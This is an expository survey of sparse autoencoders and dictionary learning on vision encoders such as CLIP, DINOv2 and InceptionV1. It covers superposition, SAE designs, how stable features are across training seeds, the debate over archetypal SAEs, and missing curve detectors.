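# Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning on vision and self-supervised embedding models

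## What are sparse dictionaries, and which vision models are they applied to?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts the internal state of a larger network into a form people can inspect. The larger network turns each input into long vectors of numbers, and a single number in such a vector rarely means anything by itself. The SAE rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, which it has learned from examples. Researchers hope that each direction, called an atom, stands for one thing a person would recognise, such as a dog's snout, brickwork or the edge of an object. Fitting such sets of directions is known more broadly as dictionary learning, an idea that is several decades old.

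SAEs became popular as a tool for studying language models. Researchers now also use them on vision encoders, networks that turn an image or video clip into vectors that other software uses to classify, search or describe it. A language model's input and output are text, so someone trying to work out what an atom does can at least read the passages involved, whereas a vision encoder outputs only vectors. Some encoders were trained on captioned images and others without any text, and a dictionary may not be equally easy to describe in both cases.

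### Activations and neurons

A vision encoder passes an image's pixels through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from the previous ones. The image encoder in the base version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 entries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a paper on concept discovery, reports the same dimensions for the base version of DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone.

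Some entries, or neurons, track one property of the image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that clearly detect curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the same classifier that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. A post on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives the example of a vision neuron that fires for both "poetry" and "dice".

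In some layers, there is little reason to look at single neurons. If all of a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, every neuron changes but the network behaves exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds, as one place where this holds. Vision transformers have such a stream, and many vision SAEs take their activations from it. Analysing it requires a set of directions that need not line up with the axes.

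### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. (Elhage and colleagues call the properties "features", a word that SAE researchers also use for the entries of an SAE's code.)

They demonstrated this with a small network that had to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions, then recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the properties were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

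The drawback is interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property at full strength also registers at about 0.31 of that strength along each neighbouring direction. This does little harm if the properties rarely occur together, because the errors then rarely add up and a ReLU can filter out small ones.

This trade-off improves sharply as the number of dimensions grows. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.04. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the resulting situation as one with far more properties than neurons, but with far fewer properties active at any one time than there are neurons.

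Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron, which either fires or does not, to represent four properties that never occur together and that each call for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This argument assumes cross-entropy loss, which language models use, and Bricken and colleagues note that it may fail under squared error. Vision encoders are trained with various losses, so the argument may not apply to all of them.

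### The linear representation hypothesis

An SAE relies on an assumption about how activations are built, the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, state it formally. An activation x with n dimensions is a weighted sum of m atoms,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where every atom d_i has length one and three conditions hold:

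1. **Overcompleteness.** There are many more atoms than dimensions (m ≫ n).
2. **Near-orthogonality.** Any two different atoms are almost at right angles (|d_i · d_j| ≤ ε for some small ε).
3. **Sparsity.** At most k of the weights z_i are non-zero, and k is far smaller than m.

For a sense of scale, Fel and colleagues fitted 32,000 atoms to DINOv2 activations of 768 dimensions and allowed 8 non-zero weights per activation.

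The word "linear" describes only how the network represents its result. A network may need many layers of non-linear computation to detect a rabbit in a picture, but under the hypothesis it then represents the rabbit as a vector added to the activation.

As usually stated, the hypothesis also claims that each atom has a meaning a person can understand, which none of the three conditions requires. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore call the conditions at most necessary and not sufficient. A dictionary could satisfy all three with atoms that nobody can name. The conditions are also open to doubt, because Fel and colleagues adopted them as a working baseline and ended up proposing a different geometry for DINOv2.

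### The basic sparse autoencoder

The SAE turns this hypothesis into something one can fit to data. It computes a code z from an activation x,

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc),

and then rebuilds the activation from the code,

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The vector b is a fixed offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and restores at the end. The matrix W_enc has one row per atom, and the ReLU sets every negative result to zero, which allows most of the code to be exactly zero. The columns of W_dec are the atoms. One entry of z together with its atom makes up a feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets so as to minimise

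L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used this basic ReLU design on CLIP and DINOv2 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Their CLIP dictionary has 24,576 atoms, or 32 for every dimension of the activation. Later designs limit the number of active entries in other ways.

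An example in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary contain d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be x = (2.6, 0.8), with both offsets at zero. Two different codes rebuild x perfectly:

- 2 d₁ + 1 d₃ = (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)
- 2.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂ = (2.6, 0) + (0, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Both codes use two atoms, so counting active atoms cannot separate them. The coefficients add up to 3 in the code with d₃ and 3.4 in the code with d₂, so the L1 penalty selects the code with d₃. Infinitely many exact codes lie between these two. One that uses an amount t of d₃ must use 2.6 − 0.6t of d₁ and 0.8 − 0.8t of d₂, for a total of 3.4 − 0.4t. The total is lowest at t = 1, since a larger t would need a negative amount of d₂, which the ReLU rules out.

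The code with the lower penalty may not be the one the encoder used. If the encoder had built x from 2.6 of d₁ and 0.8 of d₂, the code with d₃ would still have the lower penalty. This kind of error is rarer when atoms are nearly orthogonal, but the three here overlap heavily (d₂ and d₃ have a cosine of 0.8).

Overlap is also why the encoding step has its own weights. The lengths of x along the three atoms are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2. If an SAE used these as its code, it would count the shared part more than once and rebuild the vector as (3.92, 2.56), far from the target. W_enc has to learn to subtract the overlap. For example, a row of (1, −0.75) for d₁ gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the right coefficient.

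An L1 penalty also pulls every active coefficient towards zero, including those that are correct. With λ = 0.32, the lowest loss comes from 1.9 d₁ + 0.9 d₃, which misses x slightly, rather than from the exact code, 2 d₁ + d₃.

Finding the exact sparse code for a large dictionary is NP-hard, and a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU can only approximate it. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose this weaker method because it can handle billions of activations, and because they worried that a more powerful search might recover structure that the network itself cannot use. Besides low reconstruction error, they wanted a decomposition in which people can say when a feature is active, changing the feature has effects later in the network that fit that description, and the features together account for a good part of what the layer does.

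### From natural images to language models

Sparse coding was first developed on images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented patterns such as edges. They modelled an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. This is almost the same objective as an SAE's, and the absolute value was one of the penalties they tried. They trained 192 patterns on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. Nearly all the learned patterns were local, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like those the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance,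 does not produce local patterns on the same kind of data.

Their procedure had no encoding layer and instead optimised the weights separately for each image. It did allow more patterns than dimensions, a case that *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined more closely.

Later researchers used a network to do the optimisation. Stevens and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from images in 2013 to word vectors in 2018 and then to transformer language models. In the best-known step, in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and they studied 4,096 features from one of them in detail. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI applied SAEs to much larger language models in 2024, and Stevens and colleagues based their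 vision SAEs on that work.

Each atom in Olshausen and Field's dictionary was a pattern of pixels, so it could be printed as a small picture. An atom in an SAE for CLIP is a direction in a space of 768 abstract dimensions and can't be displayed directly. People infer its meaning from its top-activating images, the ones in a dataset on which the feature is strongest.

### Patches and other tokens

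Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer treats pieces of an image the way a language model treats words. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives HW/P² patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The layers then update these vectors, called tokens, and pass information between them. The network also has a CLS token (short for "class"), which starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached their classifier to this token.

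With 16-pixel patches, the base CLIP encoder represents a 224-by-224-pixel image as 196 patch tokens and one CLS token. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so it has 256 patch tokens at the same resolution. The version that Fel and colleagues studied also has one CLS token and four register tokens, for a total of 261.

Registers are extra tokens, tied to no place in the image, that are added to a vision transformer to remove outliers among its patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that a few patch tokens in large encoders had a norm (length) roughly ten times that of the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, these outliers made up 2.37 per cent of patch tokens, and they tended to sit on uniform background. To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. These models recovered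 a patch's position 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8 per cent of the time from an outlier. On a benchmark of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1 per cent with ordinary patch tokens and 79.1 per cent with outliers. The encoder had apparently reused uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues retrained with registers, the outliers vanished, both in DINOv2 and in encoders that learned from labels or captions.

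*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the outliers without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses the phenomenon across architectures.

What an SAE's features describe depends on which tokens it is trained on. A dictionary for CLS tokens yields features of whole images, while one for patch tokens can also locate a feature in the picture, as long as each patch token still describes its own patch. In an encoder with outlier tokens, a feature that activates on an empty piece of sky may reflect the entire scene. Outliers can also distort training, because a token ten times as long as the others, reconstructed with the same relative error, contributes a hundred times as much to the squared error. Stevens and colleagues, who work with patch tokens, scale every activation to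 the same length before training.

### What the encoders learned from

Vision encoders with nearly identical architecture can differ completely in their training signal, and five kinds matter here.

The oldest kind of encoder learns from class labels. It is trained to assign each photograph to the right category from a fixed list, such as the thousand classes of ImageNet. The training data contains no sentences, though people chose and named the categories.

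CLIP and SigLIP are text-trained encoders, meaning that they learn by matching images with captions. CLIP has a second network for text, and training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions in the batch. SigLIP is trained in much the same way, but its loss treats each image-caption pair separately.

The remaining kinds of model are trained without text. DINO and its successor DINOv2 use self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for a different view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. VideoMAE uses masked reconstruction, in which the network receives a small part of a video clip and learns to fill in the missing pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also predicts a hidden part of its input, but it predicts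 that part's embedding (the vector a network computes for it) rather than its pixels.

Researchers have tried sparse dictionaries across this range. Chiaburu and colleagues study SigLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer of the type Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA (the image version of a JEPA), and *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to video.

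A contrast between CLIP and DINOv2 may not come from the captions, since captions are seldom the only thing that differs between encoders. In the experiments of Chiaburu and colleagues, every dictionary has 12,288 atoms, but the DINOv2 model has activations of 384 dimensions and the other two encoders have 768, so DINOv2 gets 32 atoms per dimension and the others get 16. Encoders also differ in the images they learned from.

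### Where language enters

Language can affect what people conclude about an encoder's features in three ways. The encoder may be trained on captions, a language model may write the descriptions of its features, and a language model may also judge how well those descriptions fit. A text-free encoder rules out only the first.

Whether an encoder was trained with text doesn't determine whether researchers use language models to interpret its features. Stevens and colleagues studied CLIP, which was trained with text, and interpreted its features by looking through the top-activating images. Chiaburu and colleagues studied DINOv2, which was trained without text, but used language models to interpret its features. A vision-language model described each cell of a four-by-four grid laid over a feature's top-activating images. A language model then proposed a common concept based on these descriptions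 and the feature's activations. The same language model used that concept to predict the feature's activations on other images, again from written descriptions. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A low score at the end of this chain could mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the written descriptions left out the texture or shape it responds to, or that the language model guessed badly from good descriptions. Chiaburu and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of a low score is due to the feature itself.

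## How is a dictionary fitted to a vision model, and do repeated fits agree?

A researcher who fits an SAE to a vision encoder has to choose a layer, a kind of token, a dictionary size and a way of enforcing sparsity. Each choice affects which features the SAE learns. Because an SAE starts from random weights, two runs that differ only in their random seed can also produce quite different dictionaries.

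### Layers and tokens

The choice of layer affects how sparse a code can be. Li (2026) used one training recipe on two of the twelve layers of the base DINOv2 model in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. At layer 6, a dictionary of 6,144 atoms had 552 features active on an average token and left 10.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. At layer 11, a dictionary half that size had only 76 active features and left 4.5 per cent unexplained. A sparsity penalty that works at one layer may therefore need retuning at another. Late layers are a common choice, and *Beyond SAEs* uses the penultimate layer of both CLIP and DINOv2. An earlier layer lets researchers observe the effects of changing a feature across more of the encoder.

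The choice of token determines whether a feature has a position in the image. With patch tokens, a feature's coefficients for a DINOv2 image form a 16-by-16 map that one can lay over the picture. With CLS tokens, or a single vector that the encoder pools from the whole image, a feature may indicate that a photograph contains a dog, but the code does not record where the dog is. A separate experiment might locate the dog by covering parts of the photograph and measuring how the coefficient changes.

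Image-level vectors have a different advantage in CLIP, where words have vectors in the same space, so researchers can match an atom directly to the nearest word. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained SAEs on these pooled vectors, which CLIP compares with captions.

To find out what features mean, as well as where they are active, Li compared feature maps with the outlines that people have drawn around objects in COCO, a large photo collection. Li named a feature after an object category if that category's outlines covered at least half of the feature's total activation over patches. Only 3 to 65 of 640 sampled features qualified, depending on the encoder and layer. For the median feature, the best category covered 8 to 10 per cent of the activation. COCO has no outlines for most textures and object parts, so the unnamed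 features may still respond to something recognisable.

Patch tokens also supply far more training data. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images give one image-level vector each, but in *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) extracted over 250 million DINOv2 patch tokens from them and trained on each token 50 times. Li trained SAEs on about a million DINOv2 tokens from 4,000 images, using each token roughly 80 times. Patches from the same photograph resemble one another, so a million patches cover much less variety than a million photographs would.

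### Size, training and dead features

Researchers usually rescale the activations before training. Li subtracts the average token and divides by the typical size of what remains. Researchers then set the dictionary's size as a multiple of the number of activation dimensions. *Beyond SAEs* uses multiples of 4 to 16, and Zaigrajew and colleagues use 8 to 32.

A larger dictionary does not always split broad features into narrower ones. On CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* compares dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 atoms, with about 32 and 128 active features respectively. L1 and TopK SAEs (TopK keeps only the k largest coefficients) had almost the same atom for golden retrievers at both sizes, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. A method that solves for each code separately replaced its retriever atom with six related ones in the larger dictionary, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes.

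Li's training recipe is typical. Each atom starts as a random vector of length one, and its row in the encoding matrix starts as a copy. Training runs for 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 tokens. Every atom is rescaled to length one after each step, and the L1 penalty is phased in over the first 1,000 steps.

Some features end up dead: they never activate. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no training signal from it and is unlikely to recover. One common remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Researchers can delete any remaining dead features without changing the output. In the smallest CLIP dictionaries of Zaigrajew and colleagues, TopK SAEs had 335 dead features on the training data with k = 64 and 296 with k = 256, while L1 SAEs had none. Duplicates also waste capacity, so *Beyond SAEs*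 counts an atom as usable only if it is neither dead nor a near copy of another.

### The main designs

Most SAE designs keep the basic reconstruction and change one constraint. In the table, r is the part of the activation that the atoms chosen so far do not reconstruct, and the vectors c are real activations or averages of them.

| Design | Objective or constraint | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
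| ReLU with L1 | minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ | (the basic design) |
| TopK | ‖z‖₀ ≤ k, so at most k entries are non-zero | L1 shrinks correct coefficients |
| BatchTopK | Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖₀ ≤ nk over a batch of n activations | TopK gives every activation the same k |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | minimise Σⱼ αⱼ‖x − x̂(kⱼ)‖² for k₁ < k₂ < … | a single k fits some activations badly |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | minimise Σⱼ ‖x − x̂(first mⱼ atoms)‖² for m₁ < m₂ < … | specific features take over cases from general ones |
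| Matching pursuit | choose the j with the largest dⱼ · r, subtract (dⱼ · r)dⱼ from r, repeat | the encoder sets all coefficients at once |
| Archetypal | dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 | atoms can point away from all real activations |

TopK removes the shrinkage because no penalty acts on the coefficients it keeps. However, it uses as many features for a patch of blank wall as for a patch with an eye, fur and a collar. BatchTopK instead fixes the total number of active features across a batch, so complicated patches can use more of them. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

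Two designs share the name Matryoshka. Zaigrajew and colleagues' version reconstructs each activation several times, doubling k each time, and adds up the errors. After training, it can drop the limit of k and keep every positive coefficient. On ImageNet, one such SAE left 0.7 per cent of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained, against 1.1 per cent for a TopK SAE with k = 256, but about 17 per cent of its 6,144 features were active on a typical image. That is more than 1,000 features, far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

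The other version nests the dictionary itself, so that the first few hundred atoms, for example, must give a passable reconstruction without the rest. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) notes that this design targets feature absorption, where, for example, a general "dog" feature stays inactive on poodles because a "poodle" feature already covers them. The benefit is not obvious in vision so far. In *Beyond SAEs*, recognising image classes from the single best feature of a CLIP dictionary gave an average precision over six datasets of 0.42 with the nested design, 0.48 with L1 and 0.49 with matching pursuit.

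Matching pursuit dates from 1990s signal processing. It picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the earlier example, the activation was (2.6, 0.8) and the atoms were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The L1 penalty favoured 2 of the first atom and 1 of the third. Matching pursuit starts with 2.6 of the first atom, because that atom has the largest projection. The remainder is (0, 0.8), which is 0.8 of the second atom. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so which features appear to be present depends only on the choice between the L1 penalty and matching pursuit.

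*Beyond SAEs* proposes a method that takes more computation, solving the L1 problem separately for each activation, as Olshausen and Field did, and then re-estimating the active coefficients without the penalty. The motivation is a test on synthetic data with known atoms and coefficients, where an L1 SAE with 3,072 atoms recovered the true atoms almost perfectly (average cosine 0.98), but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the coefficients with the same atoms raised the correlation to 0.975. On CLIP, solving separately for each activation produced 9,270 duplicates among 12,288 atoms when used alone, so the method also penalizes similar atoms that are active together.

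Archetypal SAEs constrain the atoms instead of the code. Every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, so it lies in their convex hull. Fel and colleagues argue that an unconstrained atom may point in a direction the encoder never produces, so activating it might not trigger any meaningful mechanism. Learning weights over 250 million tokens for every atom is infeasible, so they first reduce the tokens to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. A relaxed version adds a small free vector of length at most δ to each atom. *Into the Rabbit Hull* built its DINOv2 dictionary with an archetypal SAE.

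### Older factorisations

Researchers decomposed the activations of vision networks well before SAEs became popular. Fel and colleagues write the older methods and SAEs as one problem. With one activation per row of a matrix A, one code per row of Z and one atom per row of D, all of them minimise ‖A − ZD‖². They differ in what they allow:

- **K-means (the ACE method).** Each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so every activation belongs to one cluster.
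- **Principal component analysis (ICE).** The atoms are perpendicular to each other.
- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT).** Neither Z nor D has negative entries.
- **SAEs.** An encoding layer computes Z from A, with few non-zero entries per row.

CRAFT takes crops from images of one class and uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to break down their activations in an image classifier into a short list of parts and textures for that class. Like an SAE, it explains each activation as a sum of atoms with non-negative weights. NMF also requires the atoms to be non-negative, which suits convolutional classifiers whose activations have passed through a ReLU. A transformer's residual stream has negative entries, so Fel and colleagues used two variants for their comparison. Semi-NMF allows atoms to have negative entries, and convex NMF builds atoms from non-negative combinations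 of data points, much as an archetypal SAE does.

SAEs train on small batches with standard deep-learning software, so they can handle hundreds of millions of tokens and thousands of atoms covering all classes at once. A trained SAE computes the code of a new image in one step, whereas the older methods usually have to solve an optimisation problem. SAEs also reconstruct better at the same sparsity. Fel and colleagues compared six methods on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and codes that were 90 per cent zeros. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the atoms of two runs, after pairing them as well as possible.

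| Method | Variance explained (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9 | 0.710 |
| TopK | 89.5 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9 | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 |

### How much two runs share

The low stability of ordinary SAEs first drew wide attention in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, once using the atoms and once using the rows of the encoding matrix. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42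 per cent of their features. SAEs for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single run. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35 per cent of a run's features still appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap between runs fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training.

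Dictionaries fitted to vision encoders also agree only partly across seeds. In *Beyond SAEs*, about 4,000 of the 12,288 atoms in an L1 dictionary for CLIP recurred across three seeds with an average cosine above 0.7. Fel and colleagues interpret their average cosine of about 0.5 for TopK on DINOv2 to mean that roughly half the concepts recur with a new seed and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be about 0.5 if every atom had shifted by 60 degrees. In the language models, though, Paulo and Belrose found two separate groups of atoms, one with close matches and one without.

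### Do archetypal SAEs solve the problem?

According to the comparison on DINOv2, a relaxed archetypal SAE raises stability from 0.542 to 0.927 and explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than TopK. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute what this shows. The archetypal runs all began with the same k-means centres as atoms, so their final dictionaries may have agreed simply because they started out identical.

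To test this, Brzozowski and Chung used the public example code for archetypal SAEs, which works with DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits. They measured the distance between two runs as one minus the average cosine of paired atoms, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| Condition | Distance between runs | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2 |
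| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the same starting point was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. The archetypal constraint reduced explained variance by about 3 percentage points here. The reduction was considerably larger on activations from Pythia-160M, where the archetypal SAE explained 75.8 per cent of the variance, compared with 93.7 per cent for the randomly started TopK SAE.

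Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starting points, but only on the language model. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence here. After 50 million tokens, the distance between two archetypal runs had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between two TopK runs was down to 0.17.

Their second objection is that the cosine can be high because all activations share a large average component, which makes vectors built from them point in broadly the same direction whatever else they represent. The average cosine between the k-means centres for DINOv2 was 0.298, and it dropped to almost zero once Brzozowski and Chung had subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. In the original results, the archetypal atoms had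 a stable rank (a measure of how many directions they spread over) of 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK. The low value would fit a shared component. Fel and colleagues interpret it as useful structure, and it could reflect both.

The rebuttal covers only one image class and one layer of one language model, with default settings throughout. It still undercuts the stability claim, because the original comparison never separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. The constraint may still have other benefits. In one test by Fel and colleagues, SAEs had to recover the separate objects in synthetic collages from DINOv2's activations, and accuracy was 0.94 for relaxed archetypal SAEs and 0.81 for TopK. The k-means start may also have contributed to that result.

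### Carrying an edit from one run to another

Two atoms can point the same way while their features activate on different patches. Li therefore compared what paired features do. An ablation removes a feature's contribution from every token, after which the rest of the encoder runs as usual. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner from another seed, and computed

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

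where δ and δ′ are the changes that the first and second ablation cause in the encoder's output. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first, but half as large, just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Atoms | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
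| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

Li used the second of these settings to develop the test, so it is weaker evidence than the others. Layer and dictionary size made a large difference, but whether the encoder was trained with text made almost none. When Li shuffled the partners among trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, and none passed for SAEs with random atoms either.

In practice, a pair needed similar directions to pass, but similar directions were not enough. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. This is because the error at the edited layer, 1 + r² − 2rcρ, depends on more than the cosine c between the atoms. It also depends on ρ, which measures how much the two features activate on the same tokens, and on r, their relative strength. With c = 0.96, r = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the error is 0.66, even though the atoms are almost parallel. Predicting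 a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in the three main settings.

These SAEs all used the L1 design and only 4,000 training images. Since longer training increased overlap in the language models, more data might also raise the pass rates.

### Are unstable features real?

A feature that does not recur across fits is not necessarily noise. Suppose an encoder represents the hue of a patch as a point on a circle in a plane. Atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild every hue with at most two active features, and so can atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest atoms of the two dictionaries have a cosine of only 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would match none of them. Yet both dictionaries describe the same plane equally well, and the atom at 60 degrees is the sum of those at 0 and 120.

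Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in the language model GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs. The lower-dimensional subspace that these unstable features spanned together did reappear across runs. The team also compared the effects of removing unstable and stable features, removing four times as many unstable ones because they activate less often. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction.

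However, a shared region does not make the features interchangeable. Li also tried to replace a feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. In each of the three main settings, this worked for at most 11 of the pairs with dissimilar directions. Two dictionaries may cover the same region but divide up the images differently.

Because repeated fits disagree, one dictionary should not be treated as the encoder's definitive list of features. Paulo and Belrose found that many features unique to one run had good descriptions, so any single run probably misses other features that are just as clear. For example, Fel and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature for the shadows of dogs. If a second dictionary lacked this feature, that would be poor evidence that DINOv2 does not represent those shadows. Feature counts are equally unreliable because they change with the design, the dictionary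 size and the seed.

Agreement between runs is better evidence if the runs began from different starting points. On the synthetic data in *Beyond SAEs*, dictionaries that agreed across seeds also tended to be closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90. However, that data was built from sparse sums of fixed directions. If a real encoder organises its activations differently, SAEs with different seeds could still agree, because they all fit the same kind of description.

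## What do dictionaries find in image classifiers and in CLIP?

A dictionary is easier to judge when researchers already know some of what a network represents. The best example is InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014 whose neurons researchers had catalogued in detail before anyone fitted an SAE to it. CLIP has no comparable catalogue, so most work on it describes whatever features the dictionary finds.

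### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Curve detectors are neurons that fire for a curved edge in a particular orientation. They are probably the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1, and they cover many orientations but leave gaps. These gaps make them a good test of dictionary learning because orientations form a circle, so researchers can tell which detectors are missing before they fit a dictionary. Researchers can also draw artificial curves at any angle and check whether a new feature responds as expected, without interpreting photographs.

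*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained L1 SAEs on the classifier's five early layers, with two to eight atoms per neuron. A convolutional network has one activation for each position in a grid over the image. Gorton sampled ten positions per ImageNet image and favoured those with large activations, because most positions show background and have small activations. In the layer with the curve detectors, some SAE features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded strongly to artificial curves at orientations that no neuron covered.

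The network therefore had information about these orientations, spread over several neurons, but it may not have a separate detector for each. Orientation is circular, like the hue in the earlier example, and a dictionary of another size might have atoms at other angles.

SAEs also split up neurons that had been hard to interpret. The SAE separated a neuron that responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Another neuron, which fires for curves in two very different orientations, decomposed mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but a stronger penalty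 changes which codes minimize the SAE's loss, regardless of which features the network uses.

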